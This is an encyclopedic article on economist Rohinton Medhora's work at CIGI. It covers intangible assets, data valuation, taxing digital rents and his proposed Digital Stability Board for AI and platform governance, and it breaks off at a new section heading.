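# Rohinton Medhora on global data governance and the gaps in AI governance

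## From development economics to internet governance: Medhora's career to 2017

Rohinton P. Medhora is a Canadian economist who was president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, from May 2012 to August 2022. He is best known for arguing that more and more wealth lies in software, patents and data instead of factories and goods, and that the tools of economists and governments have not kept up. He set this out for a general audience in May 2025 in *The Invisible Economy*, a series of three filmed lectures published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, whose board he chairs. The last lecture covers the case for new institutions, including a "Digital Stability Board", a proposed international body for data, AI and online platforms.

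Medhora came to internet governance late, having spent most of his first twenty-five years as an economist working on money, banking and trade in poor countries.

### The economic terms

An intangible asset has economic value but no physical form, like a bakery's reputation. Intellectual property (IP) is a narrower category, made up of legal rights to exclude others from using an invention, a work or a brand. Copyright in a song, for instance, lets the songwriter charge a café for playing it. Many intangible assets fall outside IP. A shop's record of what its customers buy may be valuable even if no patent or copyright covers it, because the shop can keep it to itself.

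Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. A baker needs more flour and heat to make another loaf, but another download of a phone app costs its maker almost nothing. Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep an asset in use, and it usually comes from controlling something scarce or protected. In a city that caps the number of taxis, a licence owner earns more than it takes to keep a cab on the road, and the excess is rent.

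Together, these ideas explain why intangible assets can make a few owners very rich. Suppose a company spends $1 million writing an app and sells a million downloads at $3 each, with a marginal cost of one cent. It takes in $3 million, spends $10,000 on delivery and keeps $1.99 million after recovering its initial $1 million. If anyone could copy the app freely, competition would push the price towards one cent and the company would never recover what it spent. This is the standard case for IP. With protection, the company's income can far exceed what it spent. Economists disagree about how much of the surplus is rent and how much is a fair return for the risk that the app would fail, and that disagreement underlies most arguments about how strong IP rights should be.

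### West Africa, Ottawa and the G20

Medhora earned all his degrees at the University of Toronto and, according to Governing Health Futures 2030's *Dr Rohinton Medhora*, taught there for some years after finishing his doctorate in 1988. In his thesis, he weighed the costs and benefits of belonging to the West African Monetary Union between 1976 and 1984. Its members share a currency and a central bank, so each gives up control of its own monetary policy in return for whatever stability the common currency brings.

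In articles published in 1992 and 1995, he studied how the region's monetary unions divided seigniorage, the profit from issuing money. A central bank can print a banknote for a few cents and exchange it for goods at face value. Seigniorage is therefore a rent with a marginal cost close to zero, and countries that share a central bank have to decide who gets it. He later asked similar questions about who profits from data.

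He moved from teaching to the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian state corporation that funds research in developing countries. CIGI's announcement of his appointment as president, reproduced in On Think Tanks' *Rohinton Medhora appointed incoming president of CIGI* (2012), outlines his work at IDRC. He led two research programmes, one on how national economic reforms affected households and firms and one on trade, employment and competitiveness. He then directed IDRC's work on social and economic policy and finally became vice president of programs. He and the economist José María Fanelli edited *Financial Reform in Developing Countries* (1998) and *Finance and Competitiveness in Developing Countries* (2001).

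His experience in those years led him to warn against what he called "cookie cutter" economics. A reform that works in one country may fail in another, whether the model comes from a rich country or a poor one. This view is in tension with his later call for common international rules, and he can consistently support only global schemes that leave room for national differences.

Another of Medhora's early concerns was the representation of developing countries in the Group of Twenty (G20), a forum in which the leaders and ministers of major economies coordinate policy. The Think 20 (T20), a group of think tanks, sends it proposals. Most developing countries have no seat in the G20, and in May 2010 Medhora published a paper with CIGI on how the smaller ones could make themselves heard. He was already on the think tank's international board of governors, where he served from 2009 to 2014, according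 to *Welcoming Rohinton Medhora to ISID*, McGill University's notice of his present professorship. He took over as CIGI's president on 19 May 2012.

### CIGI and its money

Jim Balsillie founded CIGI in 2001, when he was co-chief executive of Research In Motion, which made the BlackBerry phone. He gave it $20 million, his fellow chief executive Mike Lazaridis added $10 million, and the Government of Canada matched the total in 2003. Federal and provincial governments later put $50 million into a $69 million campus. In 2019, Ontario withdrew funding of about $3.2 million a year. CIGI cut 32 jobs over that year and the next as its budget fell from $12 million to $8 million, though it still held $175 million in assets.

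Balsillie, CIGI's founder, came from the smartphone business, where much of a company's value lies in patents and software, and he became a public advocate on the subject. In November 2018, as CIGI's chair, he gave the keynote speech at a statistical forum of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The speech is assigned reading in Medhora's lecture series. Balsillie may have influenced CIGI's turn towards data as much as its president did.

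When Medhora arrived, CIGI focused mainly on international relations and finance. His predecessor, Thomas Bernes, had held senior posts at the IMF and the World Bank, and CIGI recruited James M. Boughton, a former historian of the IMF, as a senior fellow. Medhora's own work covered similar subjects. *Rohinton Medhora*, a profile by the Partnership for Economic Policy, a research network whose board he chairs, lists books he co-edited on Canada's relations with Africa, international development and Canada's place in the international financial system.

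The shift toward data and technology was slow. In June 2016, the Global Commission on Internet Governance's *One Internet* (2016) still listed CIGI's research under three headings: the global economy, global security and politics, and international law. Data and technology had no programme of their own. That same month Medhora published a policy brief on the G20's development agenda, and in January 2017 he published an essay on trade governance. Three of the four research areas in CIGI's strategic plan for 2025 to 2030 cover AI, data and digital security. The internet commission was CIGI's first large step toward that focus.

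### The Global Commission on Internet Governance

CIGI and Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, launched the Commission in January 2014. They feared the internet was breaking into separate national and commercial pieces. At a United Nations telecommunications conference in 2012, some governments had pressed for more control over the network, while others defended the existing arrangement, in which companies, engineers and civil society share decisions with states. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired the 29-member Commission, which included the political scientist Joseph Nye, the economist Michael Spence and the computer scientist Wendy Hall.

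Fen Osler Hampson directed CIGI's security programme and co-directed the Commission. In *Improving Internet Governance* (2018), he told IDRC, one of the Commission's funders, that the commissioners had held nine meetings around the world and drawn on about 50 research papers. They also used two opinion surveys by the polling firm Ipsos, covering 23 countries and Hong Kong. Ipsos interviewed people by telephone or face to face in Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Tunisia, where it had no online panels. The Commission released its report on 21 June 2016 at a ministerial meeting of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Cancún, according to the University of Southampton's same-day announcement, *The future of the Internet is at risk say global web experts* (2016).

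The sponsors included the governments of Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands, Jordan and the United Kingdom, the province of Ontario, the MacArthur Foundation, IDRC, the OECD and the consultancy McKinsey. The heads of two of the sponsors, McKinsey and the OECD, were also commissioners. McKinsey's researchers supplied many of the economic estimates, including one that the internet contributed $6.3 trillion to world output in 2014.

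The Global Commission on Internet Governance described three possible futures. In the worst, crime, surveillance and clumsy regulation drive people offline. In the middle one, some users get most of the gains, and more than three billion people stay unconnected. In the best, access spreads and governments and industry manage the risks together. To reach the best future, the commissioners called for a "social compact" among governments, companies, engineers and citizens, and proposed relying mainly on norms rather than detailed regulation.

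This is largely a programme of soft law, meaning non-binding standards, principles and codes of conduct. Film age ratings in American cinemas are an example. No federal law requires a cinema to turn a fourteen-year-old away from a violent film, but cinemas usually do. Soft law is quicker to agree on than a treaty and easier to revise, but anyone willing to accept the criticism can ignore it.

The commissioners recommended that governments rely first on competition to provide internet access, and use public money where markets fell short. They accepted "zero-rating", in which a phone company lets customers use chosen websites without charge, but opposed exclusive zero-rating deals where customers had little choice of provider. They said states should intercept communications only for legitimate purposes, under public laws and independent oversight, and should never make companies weaken encryption.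 They also wanted laws requiring companies to report serious data breaches.

They were sceptical of treaties limiting cyber weapons, because inspectors cannot verify compliance and the same code can be used for attack and defence. They urged states to agree instead on targets that must not be attacked, starting with the internet's core infrastructure.

Two of the commissioners' positions bear directly on Medhora's later subject. They thought people should know how companies use their personal data and should be able to pay for a service instead of handing over that data. They also opposed most laws that force companies to store data inside a country's borders, citing estimates that such laws often reduce a country's output per person by more than one percent.

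The other concerns algorithms, the procedures by which software ranks, scores and recommends. The commissioners worried that secret algorithms determined who got a loan or a job, but they doubted that companies should have to publish them. They reasoned that if Google disclosed exactly how it ranks pages, firms that sell higher rankings would exploit the details and make the results worse for everyone. They discussed "algorithmic verifiability", under which a company would disclose enough for outsiders to test an algorithm's effects without seeing its code, but recommended only that governments, companies and civil society study the matter together.

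### What came of it

The first reviews were lukewarm in places. Ermert (2016), in *As OECD Gathers, Call For New Internet Social Compact*, found a number of the recommendations well known, some "surprisingly technical" and some interesting. Hampson counted at least 1,825 news stories about the Commission and its research, 104 of them on the final report. He also reported 81,000 views of the research papers, but nearly 38,000 of those came through Google advertisements for a single paper. He conceded that it was hard to show a clear effect on policy and that the Commission had at times "chased issues rather than leading the pack".

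Some of what the commissioners wanted happened. They had asked that the technical community keep control of the internet's central registry of names and numbers, and that no single interest control it. On 1 October 2016 the United States government gave up its oversight of that registry, but it had announced the plan in 2014, so the Commission was backing a change already under way. European Union law has required companies to report serious breaches of personal data to regulators since May 2018, but the EU adopted that law in April 2016, two months before *One Internet* appeared. Britain, one of the Commission's sponsors, acted against the Commission's position on encryption in November 2016 by passing the Investigatory Powers Act, which allows ministers, with a judge's approval, to order companies to remove encryption they have applied.

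Medhora's documented role in the Global Commission on Internet Governance was small. The Commission did not list him among its commissioners or secretariat. His name appears in an alphabetical list of well over a hundred people whom the Commission thanked, and again as president in CIGI's list of staff. As head of one of the two institutions that created the Commission, he presumably had a say in CIGI's decision to back it, but Bildt and his colleagues were responsible for its conclusions.

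Medhora may have disagreed with some of the Commission's positions. His lecture series assigns Jesse Hirsh's article "USMCA May Have Closed the Door on Data Localization Too Soon", about the North American trade agreement and the kind of data storage rules the Commission disliked, though assigning it doesn't mean he endorses it. The Commission also wanted governance to become more distributed, while Medhora later argued for a new central forum.

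### "New Thinking on Innovation"

In November 2017 CIGI published *New Thinking on Innovation*, a collection of essays that made the economics of IP more central to its work. The contributors included Spence, who had recently served on the internet commission, and Domenico Lombardi, who had been running CIGI's programme on the global economy, alongside legal scholars such as Myra Tawfik and Gus Van Harten. People who had written about finance and trade were now writing about who owns ideas. Medhora assigns the collection in his lectures for the episode on what governments can do, where he discusses public procurement and patent collectives, pools of patents that companies hold in common. He developed his own version of the argument over the following year, in a policy brief and several shorter essays.

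## The 2018 essays on data, intellectual property and AI

In the autumn of 2018 Medhora published two pieces that contain much of the economic argument he made later. One is a short essay on the international governance of AI, and the other is a CIGI policy brief, mainly about what governments should do at home. The Global Solutions Initiative, which supplies policy ideas to the G20, also published a version of the brief.

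### From cheap copies to rising inequality

In *Rethinking Policy in a Digital World*, Medhora (2018) starts with the high upfront cost and low marginal cost of ideas, which favour whoever sells the most. The app in the earlier example cost $1 million to write, or $1 for each of its million customers. A rival with the same development cost but only 100,000 customers would have to recover $10 from each.

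Being first also helps, particularly when a company's technology becomes the standard that others must use. Inventors benefit from working near other inventors, so places that already produce a lot of IP have an advantage. Medhora concludes that a few firms in a few countries will own most of the valuable IP and collect large rents, partly because the law protects it and partly because they were first. He expects the distribution of income and wealth to worsen before it improves, if it ever does.

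How long any one company's rents last is less certain. Dan Ciuriak, an economist and CIGI senior fellow, agrees that digital markets tend towards a single dominant firm. But at a seminar for civil servants, which appears in the Canada School of Public Service's *The Importance of the Intangibles Economy* (2021), he pointed out that Yahoo, America Online and MySpace all once led their markets. Inequality can still persist, because rents may pass from one set of rich shareholders to another. Much depends on who owns the shares and how governments tax them.

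### What the stock-market figures measure

Medhora notes that intangible assets made up one-sixth of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 1975 and five-sixths in 2015. He adds that Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Facebook were together worth about US$4.2 trillion, while their tangible assets came to US$225 billion, or about 5 percent.

Ocean Tomo, the consultancy that produced the S&P series, estimates intangible assets indirectly. It subtracts the companies' net tangible assets from their stock-market value and attributes the remainder to intangibles. This method is reasonable up to a point. Statistics Canada's *Latest Developments in the Canadian Economic Accounts* gives the example of a Ms. Jones, who lists her business's vehicle, computer and furniture on its balance sheet but omits its data because she doesn't know what the data is worth. She expects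 a buyer to pay much more than the listed total.

But the remainder also includes everything else that moves share prices, so the measure can't separate IP from brand loyalty, monopoly power or investors' optimism. A company worth $100 million with $20 million in tangible assets is 80 percent intangible by this measure. If a market panic halves its share price, it becomes 60 percent intangible, even if it hasn't lost a patent or a customer.

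The timing of the rise in intangibles also fits Medhora's argument poorly. A slide at the Canada School seminar put the intangible share at 17 percent in 1975 and 68 percent in 1995, so about three-quarters of the rise he cites came before Google existed. Share prices in 1975 were also recovering from a crash, which made the starting figure unusually low. Other methods give lower numbers. Smedes's *Valuing data as an asset* cites a 2008 estimate that American companies' intangible assets equalled roughly half the value of the S&P 500.

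Medhora's other figure is more reliable. He takes it from Jonathan Haskel and Stian Westlake's book *Capitalism Without Capital*, which reports that businesses in developed countries invest 10 to 13 percent of GDP in intangible assets, more than they invest in tangible ones. Such spending is hard to measure, but it doesn't swing with every move in the stock market.

### Competition and foreign takeovers

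Medhora wants governments to help domestic firms acquire IP and to restrain firms with too much market power. To help domestic firms, governments could set up patent collectives, buy from small local companies and make sure that publicly funded universities commercialise their inventions well. He describes the benefit of IP protection as a bell curve, which falls once protection becomes too strong, but he doesn't estimate where it peaks.

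On market power, he notes a trend towards treating big data companies as natural monopolies, meaning businesses that can serve a whole market more cheaply than several rivals could. His example of a remedy is the break-up of telephone companies in the early 1980s. The two ideas are in tension, because splitting up a true natural monopoly raises costs. The usual answer is to keep it whole and regulate its prices. When the United States broke up AT&T in 1984, it separated long-distance calls, where rivals could compete, from local networks, which remained regulated monopolies. Medhora doesn't identify a similar dividing line inside a search engine or a social network.

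When a country's currency falls, imports cost more and foreigners pay less for its exports, so its trade deficit usually shrinks once buyers adjust. Medhora makes the less familiar point that foreigners also pay less for the country's companies and their IP.

Suppose a software firm is for sale at 100 million crowns and one crown buys one US dollar. The crown then depreciates by 20 percent, to 80 cents. An American buyer who would have paid $100 million now pays $80 million for the same patents and staff.

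This works only if the price in crowns stays the same. Suppose the firm earns all its profit, $10 million a year, from American customers, and investors value it at ten times its profit. The depreciation raises that profit from 10 million crowns to 12.5 million, so the owners ask for 125 million crowns. That is $100 million at the new rate, so the discount disappears. A firm that earns its profit at home does become cheaper in dollars, but its profit also falls from $10 million to $8 million, so the buyer's rate of return stays the same.

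The economist Bruce Blonigen argued in 1997 that a firm is a bargain for a foreign buyer when its owners price it by what it can earn locally but the buyer could use its technology worldwide. As evidence, he found that between 1975 and 1992 a weaker dollar made Japanese companies more likely to buy American firms in industries where such technology mattered.

Medhora illustrates the danger with DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought for £400 million in 2014, before the laboratory had any revenue. He quotes the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, who thought Britain would have been better off with an independent DeepMind and asked whether the government should buy it back. The sale is an example of a country losing a firm early. A weak currency had little to do with it, since the pound was fairly strong in early 2014.

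Medhora acknowledges that Google brought money and expertise. DeepMind needed the money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt the same year. An independent laboratory would have had to find other investors willing to bear such losses. Blocking sales could also discourage people from starting companies, since many founders hope to sell theirs.

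He proposes reviewing foreign takeovers and looking closely at how the parties share later revenue. Britain has since introduced a limited form of the first. Since January 2022, buyers have had to notify the government of many takeovers of AI companies, and ministers can block a deal on national security grounds. They can't use that law to keep a promising firm British for economic reasons, which is what Hogarth had in mind.

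### Interest rates, prices and the safety net

Medhora also borrows three warnings for central banks from Haskel and Westlake. Official statistics miss much intangible investment, so policy makers misjudge the size of the economy. Lenders dislike intangible assets as collateral, so companies that own them rely more on shareholders and respond less to interest rates. And when another copy of a product costs almost nothing to make, prices don't rise faster as the economy nears full capacity, which makes inflation a poorer signal.

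He thought that machine learning might bring a long decline in prices and that governments might then have to support spending with a universal basic income or direct cash payments. Consumer prices in Canada instead rose every year from 2018 to 2025, with inflation peaking at 8.1 percent in June 2022. Pandemic shortages and the war in Ukraine explain much of that peak, so the peak doesn't rule out falling prices later.

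Medhora expects people to change jobs more often, so he thinks childcare, pensions and help with education should be tied to the person rather than the job, letting workers keep them when they leave an employer. Taxes on rents and wealth would pay for public goods such as education. Armine Yalnizyan, a labour economist who spoke alongside Medhora in the Canada School of Public Service's *Leading in an Era of Disruption* (2022), expected population ageing to cause two and a half to three decades of labour shortages. Portable pensions would still be useful during a labour shortage, but the case for a basic income would be weaker.

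### Data as an asset

The 2018 brief is mostly about IP and barely mentions data. Medhora gave data more attention later, but his colleagues supplied much of the economics. He opened the Canada School's 2021 seminar by describing data and IP as parts of one "defining trend", then left the detail to Ciuriak and Bob Fay, CIGI's research director for the digital economy.

Ciuriak explained why data concentrates wealth. More data makes predictions more accurate, and each kind of data becomes more valuable when combined with others, which is why Facebook wanted its users' financial information. A company that knows its customers well can also charge each of them close to the most they would pay. In a talk the following year, Medhora returned to IP, saying that Canada was proud of its AI researchers but that foreign corporations were funding them and owned the results.

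Medhora wrote *Now more than ever, the world needs data stewards* with Anil Arora, then Canada's chief statistician. Arora and Medhora (2020) argued that statistical agencies should help society understand the pandemic and let policy makers correct course. They cited an estimate that Canada's stock of data, databases and data science was worth C$217 billion in 2018.

That figure comes from Statistics Canada's *The value of data in Canada* (2019), where it is the upper limit of an experimental range. The American think tank ITIF, in *Canada's Stock of Data in 2018 Was Worth Up to $164 Billion* (2020), gave the range as $118 billion to $164 billion, apparently in US dollars, which would put the lower limit near C$156 billion. The upper limit roughly equals the value of all Canada's other IP products, including software and research. Statistics Canada has since refined its assumptions, according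 to *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025).

The agency valued data by what it cost to produce. If a shop pays someone $60,000 to build a customer database, the database counts as a $60,000 investment, regardless of what it later earns. This method is now the international norm. In 2025 the System of National Accounts, the rulebook for calculating GDP, began recommending that countries treat data and databases a company builds for itself as capital assets, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*.

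Santiago Calderón (2026) applied the new rule to the United States in the working paper *Toward Economics Statistics On* and found that counting such data raises average economic growth between 2002 and 2024 by only 0.07 percentage points a year. The effect on the sources of growth is larger. In *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner found that counting data increases the contribution of information technology by about a third.

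Other economists have tried to measure the value of data. In *The Missing Value of Data*, Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp compared companies' forecasts of their own sales with forecasts that anyone could make from the previous year's revenue. They attributed the companies' extra accuracy to private data, and concluded that GDP leaves out data worth about 1.5 percent of its total.

Fernald (2026), in *Comment on "The Missing Value of Data"*, would cut this figure to about 0.5 percent. Half of the original figure depends on the assumption that consumers receive free benefits equal in value to the data investment. The rest is too high, he argues, because the public knows more than last year's revenue. Companies issued most of their forecasts for 2008 in the first three months of that year, when anyone reading the news could see a downturn coming. For comparison, he puts uncounted investment in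 databases at about 3 percent of GDP, and a wider group of uncounted intangibles, including branding and training, at about 9.5 percent.

The forecasting model also implies that data loses 75 to 80 percent of its value each year. A company could hardly dominate a market for long by stockpiling data that loses value so quickly, although data used to train AI may keep its value longer.

Ciuriak (2025), in *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data*, comes closer to Medhora's concern with rent. He argues that cost-based figures leave out the extra profit companies make by knowing more than their customers and competitors, which he puts at more than 2 percent of US GDP. His estimate has the same weakness as the S&P 500 figures, since high profits may also come from a brand, a patent or a lack of competition. He also warns that investment in data may not pay for itself below a certain scale, so a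 small country like Canada can't get rich simply by collecting more of it.

### A universal ethics for AI

In *Three Paths Towards Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Medhora (2018) discussed the international side of AI governance. The United Nations University published the essay on 28 October, shortly after news broke that an experimental Amazon recruiting tool had marked down job applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The tool had been trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. Medhora wrote that Amazon shut the project down that October, but Reuters, which broke the story, reported that the company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

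Because software can absorb prejudice, Medhora wanted a universal ethical standard for algorithms, similar to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He acknowledged that states often violate the Declaration. But it gives lawmakers a model and critics a basis for criticism, and he wrote that violating it ultimately carries penalties, "as with the International Court of Justice".

The last point is wrong. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948 as a resolution, not a treaty. Much of it became binding only through later agreements, chiefly two covenants that took effect in 1976. The International Court of Justice settles disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. It can't try a company or punish an official, and a state can't bring a case there merely because another has broken the Declaration. The court has referred to the Declaration's principles,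 as in its 1980 ruling against Iran for holding American diplomats hostage, but its authority in that case came from treaties.

Governments have since produced a declaration and a treaty on AI. In November 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It opposes using AI for mass surveillance or for "social scoring", in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour. The Recommendation is not legally binding, and China, which adopted it, still runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems. The United States, which wasn't a member in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and then announced that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

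The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a binding AI convention for signature in September 2024. Canada, Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Union have signed it, but it needs five ratifications to take effect and was not yet in force at the end of 2025. Governments that ratify it may choose how to deal with private companies and needn't apply it to national security. The convention has no court of its own. Medhora was right that governments could agree on common principles, but they have not created the penalties he imagined.

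### Taxing the rents

The tax passage in the essay is almost identical to the one in the policy brief. Medhora accepts that profits from new technology should go to the companies that own it, but he wants governments to tax the rents and rely less on consumption taxes. Economists have long favoured taxes on land rent, because an owner can't respond by moving the land or making less of it.

IP is much easier to move. Ciuriak told the Canada School seminar that American companies had shifted so much of it to Ireland for tax reasons that Irish GDP surged in a single year. A tax on rents may also discourage invention if it takes part of the reward for risk. Medhora calls Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots an interesting variant, but it fits his own argument poorly because a small manufacturer with many competitors may own robots and earn no rent.

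Medhora recognised that countries would have to cooperate. In October 2021 more than 130 of them agreed on a two-part plan negotiated through the OECD. Under the first part, the largest multinationals would pay more tax where their customers are. If a company had €100 billion in revenue and €30 billion in profit, the plan would set aside the first €10 billion of profit (10 percent of revenue) and let its customers' countries tax a quarter of the remaining €20 billion, or €5 billion. Governments missed their June 2024 deadline for signing the necessary treaty.

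The second part, a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, has gone further. The European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan have all introduced it. Medhora thought the rate was low, and told the Canada School that the economist Joseph Stiglitz had calculated a rate closer to 20 or 25 percent. In January 2026, however, the countries in the agreement exempted American multinationals, which include all five companies in Medhora's brief, from its main cross-border rules. These multinationals still owe the minimum taxes that other countries charge on profits earned there.

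Canada also tried to act alone, with a 3 percent tax on large digital companies' revenue from Canadian users. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax in June 2025, and Canada announced later that month that it would repeal it.

### A route to development

Medhora's third concern was poorer countries. He argued that since the industrial revolution, countries have usually grown rich by moving large numbers of workers into simple manufacturing and then into more valuable work. Britain did so first, followed by Germany, France and later East Asia. He thought AI would close this path by automating routine jobs, and called finding another "the defining economic, social and security issue of our age". He briefly suggested sharing technology with poorer countries and providing things that benefit all countries, such as a clean environment and a stable financial system.

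The path was narrowing before modern AI. The economist Dani Rodrik showed in 2016 that developing countries were losing factory jobs at lower incomes than earlier industrialisers had, and he blamed much of this on trade. Vietnam has continued to grow by exporting clothes and electronics, so the path has not closed entirely. Language models threaten office work more directly than sewing, so they may be a greater danger to call centres in the Philippines than to garment factories in Bangladesh.

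Poor countries may initially have less to lose and less to gain from AI. IMF staff estimated in January 2024 that AI would affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 percent in low-income ones. Another IMF study, *The Global Impact of AI*, found that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. That result comes from a model built on the assumption that richer countries were better prepared to use the technology.

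The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (2025) reports a similar warning from the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, that people without electricity or internet access cannot take part in the AI revolution. Medhora doesn't mention these older technologies in his essay, but the lack of them may be the first obstacle for the poorest countries.

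## The proposed Digital Stability Board, from 2019 to 2026

The proposed Digital Stability Board (DSB) is modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation after the banking crisis. Medhora has argued for the DSB in several places, but his CIGI colleague Bob Fay appears to have proposed it first.

### Origins of the idea

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to found the IMF and the World Bank. Balsillie (2018), in *Why We Need a Second Bretton Woods Gathering*, asked the IMF to bring its members together again to agree on rules for the digital economy, but he did not propose a new organisation. He argued that opening markets to factory goods increases competition, while opening them to software and data helps the largest firms grow larger. He wanted governments to settle cyber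 security, fair access to data and IP, and the protection of privacy and democracy together.

In a 2019 Irish Times article, *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*, Fay suggested launching a Digital Stability Board through the International Grand Committee, which was meeting in Dublin that week. The Committee's members were legislators from 11 countries. They could question technology companies in public, but they had no regulators under their command.

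The Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* published an article with the same proposal that year. The reprint by the Global Solutions Initiative lists no author. The article shares several phrases with Fay's signed article, including the warning that the misuse of data could make the financial crisis "pale in comparison", so Fay probably wrote it or helped write it. Nothing in it suggests that Medhora was involved.

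Medhora used the Bretton Woods comparison in a December 2019 interview with Gateway House, *New norms for globalisation's digital challenges*, and credited the phrase to CIGI as a whole. In April 2020, he and Taylor Owen, a professor at McGill University, made it the theme of their Project Syndicate essay, *A Post-COVID-19 Digital Bretton Woods*. They thought the pandemic had made large reforms easier to imagine, since governments were already supporting businesses and regulating personal behaviour in ways that had seemed unthinkable.

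Fay and Medhora (2021) combined the two ideas in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*, a brief for the T20 while Italy chaired the G20. They called for a Bretton Woods-style agreement and a DSB to put it into practice, and cited Fay's 2019 essay as the source of the proposal for the Board.

The IMF, created at Bretton Woods, has a founding treaty and hundreds of billions of dollars to lend, so a government that needs a loan has to listen to it. The DSB would be closer to the FSB, which has no treaty and no money to lend, so it would be much weaker than the name Bretton Woods implies.

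### Three digital spheres

Fay and Medhora divide the digital world into American, European and Chinese spheres. The United States relies on private companies and shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. It has also used trade agreements to keep data flowing across borders, often to those companies. The European Union has no technology giants of its own and concentrates on regulation, particularly of personal data. China keeps data inside its borders, supports its own large companies and tries to shape technical standards abroad.

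China, the EU and the United States had about 2.2 billion inhabitants in 2021, or 28 percent of the world's population, so most people live outside all three spheres. A Kenyan company that handles Europeans' personal data has to follow European privacy law, although Kenya had no vote on it. Medhora told Gateway House that countries such as Canada and India could join one of the spheres, but he preferred a system that made the three at least minimally compatible.

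The American sphere has become more restrictive since 2021. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for free data flows in talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and since April 2025 it has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' personal data to China. If the United States and China both treat data as a security matter, even minimal compatibility will be harder to negotiate.

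### How the Board would work

Under the 2021 plan, G20 leaders would set the Board's overall goals. A plenary would meet at least once a year to choose priorities and oversee the work. Governments, regulators, standards bodies, civil society and the platforms would form working groups that report to the plenary. The Board would coordinate standards and policies, monitor whether countries and companies follow them, assess risks, experiment with new kinds of regulation, and pass its findings to other organisations.

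Fay and Medhora would begin with technical standards, which can fill the gap until laws catch up with technology. Lawmakers often adopt these standards later. The International Organization for Standardization, the International Telecommunication Union and others already write standards for AI and data, but nobody coordinates their work.

Suppose the Board wanted an audit standard for the algorithms that recommend videos. Auditors would open 1,000 test accounts registered to 13-year-olds and count how many of the first 100 videos recommended to each account promoted extreme dieting. A working group would agree on how to set up the accounts and classify the videos, and the plenary would approve the method. Each country could still choose its own limit, so France might allow 1 percent and Brazil 3 percent.

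A year later the Board would check which members had adopted the standard, perhaps through the OECD's existing reviews of national policies. It would also review the platforms.

Suppose the share of dieting videos rose from 1 to 4 percent in nine countries in the same month. A national regulator might attribute the rise to a local trend. The Board, with figures from all nine countries, would suspect a change to the algorithm, but its staff would need the company's data and code to confirm it. Fay and Medhora expect platforms to resist such access, but argue that financial and pharmaceutical regulators already have it.

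The Board might use a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial under relaxed rules, to find a remedy. Two countries could let the platform test a new feed for teenagers for six months, then repeat the audit. The Board would send the results to governments that lack the staff to run such trials, and to the WTO, where a platform's home country might otherwise challenge the audits as a barrier to trade.

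Counting videos through test accounts requires no access to code, so this part of the audit resembles the "algorithmic verifiability" that the Global Commission on Internet Governance discussed in 2016. Much of the standard could therefore work even if companies refused to cooperate further. Finding out why the numbers changed is harder and would require someone with the legal power to demand records.

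### Are platforms like banks?

Fay and Medhora compare the platforms of 2021 with the banks of the 1990s and 2000s, which grew very large under light regulation while governments trusted them to protect their own reputations. After the crash, the FSB helped bring in stricter rules despite industry opposition.

But the FSB had much to build on. Its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, had met since 1999, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which wrote the main new rules on bank capital, had existed since 1974. The FSB mostly coordinated officials who already had legal powers at home. National supervisors could demand a bank's books, send in inspectors and, as a last resort, close the bank.

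Even then, governments could weaken the rules. The United States loosened them for mid-sized banks in 2019, and Silicon Valley Bank, one of the banks that benefited, collapsed in March 2023.

The EU's Digital Services Act is the nearest equivalent to bank supervision for platforms. It requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the risks they create, pay for yearly independent audits and give regulators access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers. China makes companies register influential recommendation algorithms with its internet regulator.

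The United States, home to most of the largest platforms, has no federal regulator with similar powers. Later in December 2025, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Act, from entering the country. AI developers face even less routine inspection. Government institutes in Britain and elsewhere test advanced models, but mostly with the developers' consent.

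Governments can also agree more easily on whether a bank is failing than on whether a post is disinformation. If a bank has lent $100 and owes its depositors $96, a loss of $5 makes it insolvent in both Beijing and Washington. No such calculation can settle whether a post is disinformation, and a government may call it that simply because it is embarrassing. Fay and Medhora would allow for differences in national values, but on political content those differences may leave governments little to coordinate.

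The comparison with banks is more convincing for shared infrastructure. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries. Like a bank failure, it spread quickly from one firm to thousands of others, and no government wanted it to happen again. A DSB would have an easier task if it began with such failures rather than with social media.

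Membership is another difficulty. Fay and Medhora attribute part of the FSB's success to forums that include civil society, but its plenary consists of officials from international bodies and 25 jurisdictions. Most developing countries have no seat, and a DSB with the same members would exclude many of the people Fay and Medhora want to help. In slides published by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, CIGI promised developing countries an explicit role. Platforms would also sit on the working groups, which would give the Board useful expertise but let companies help write the rules for their own business.

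### Taking the proposal to India

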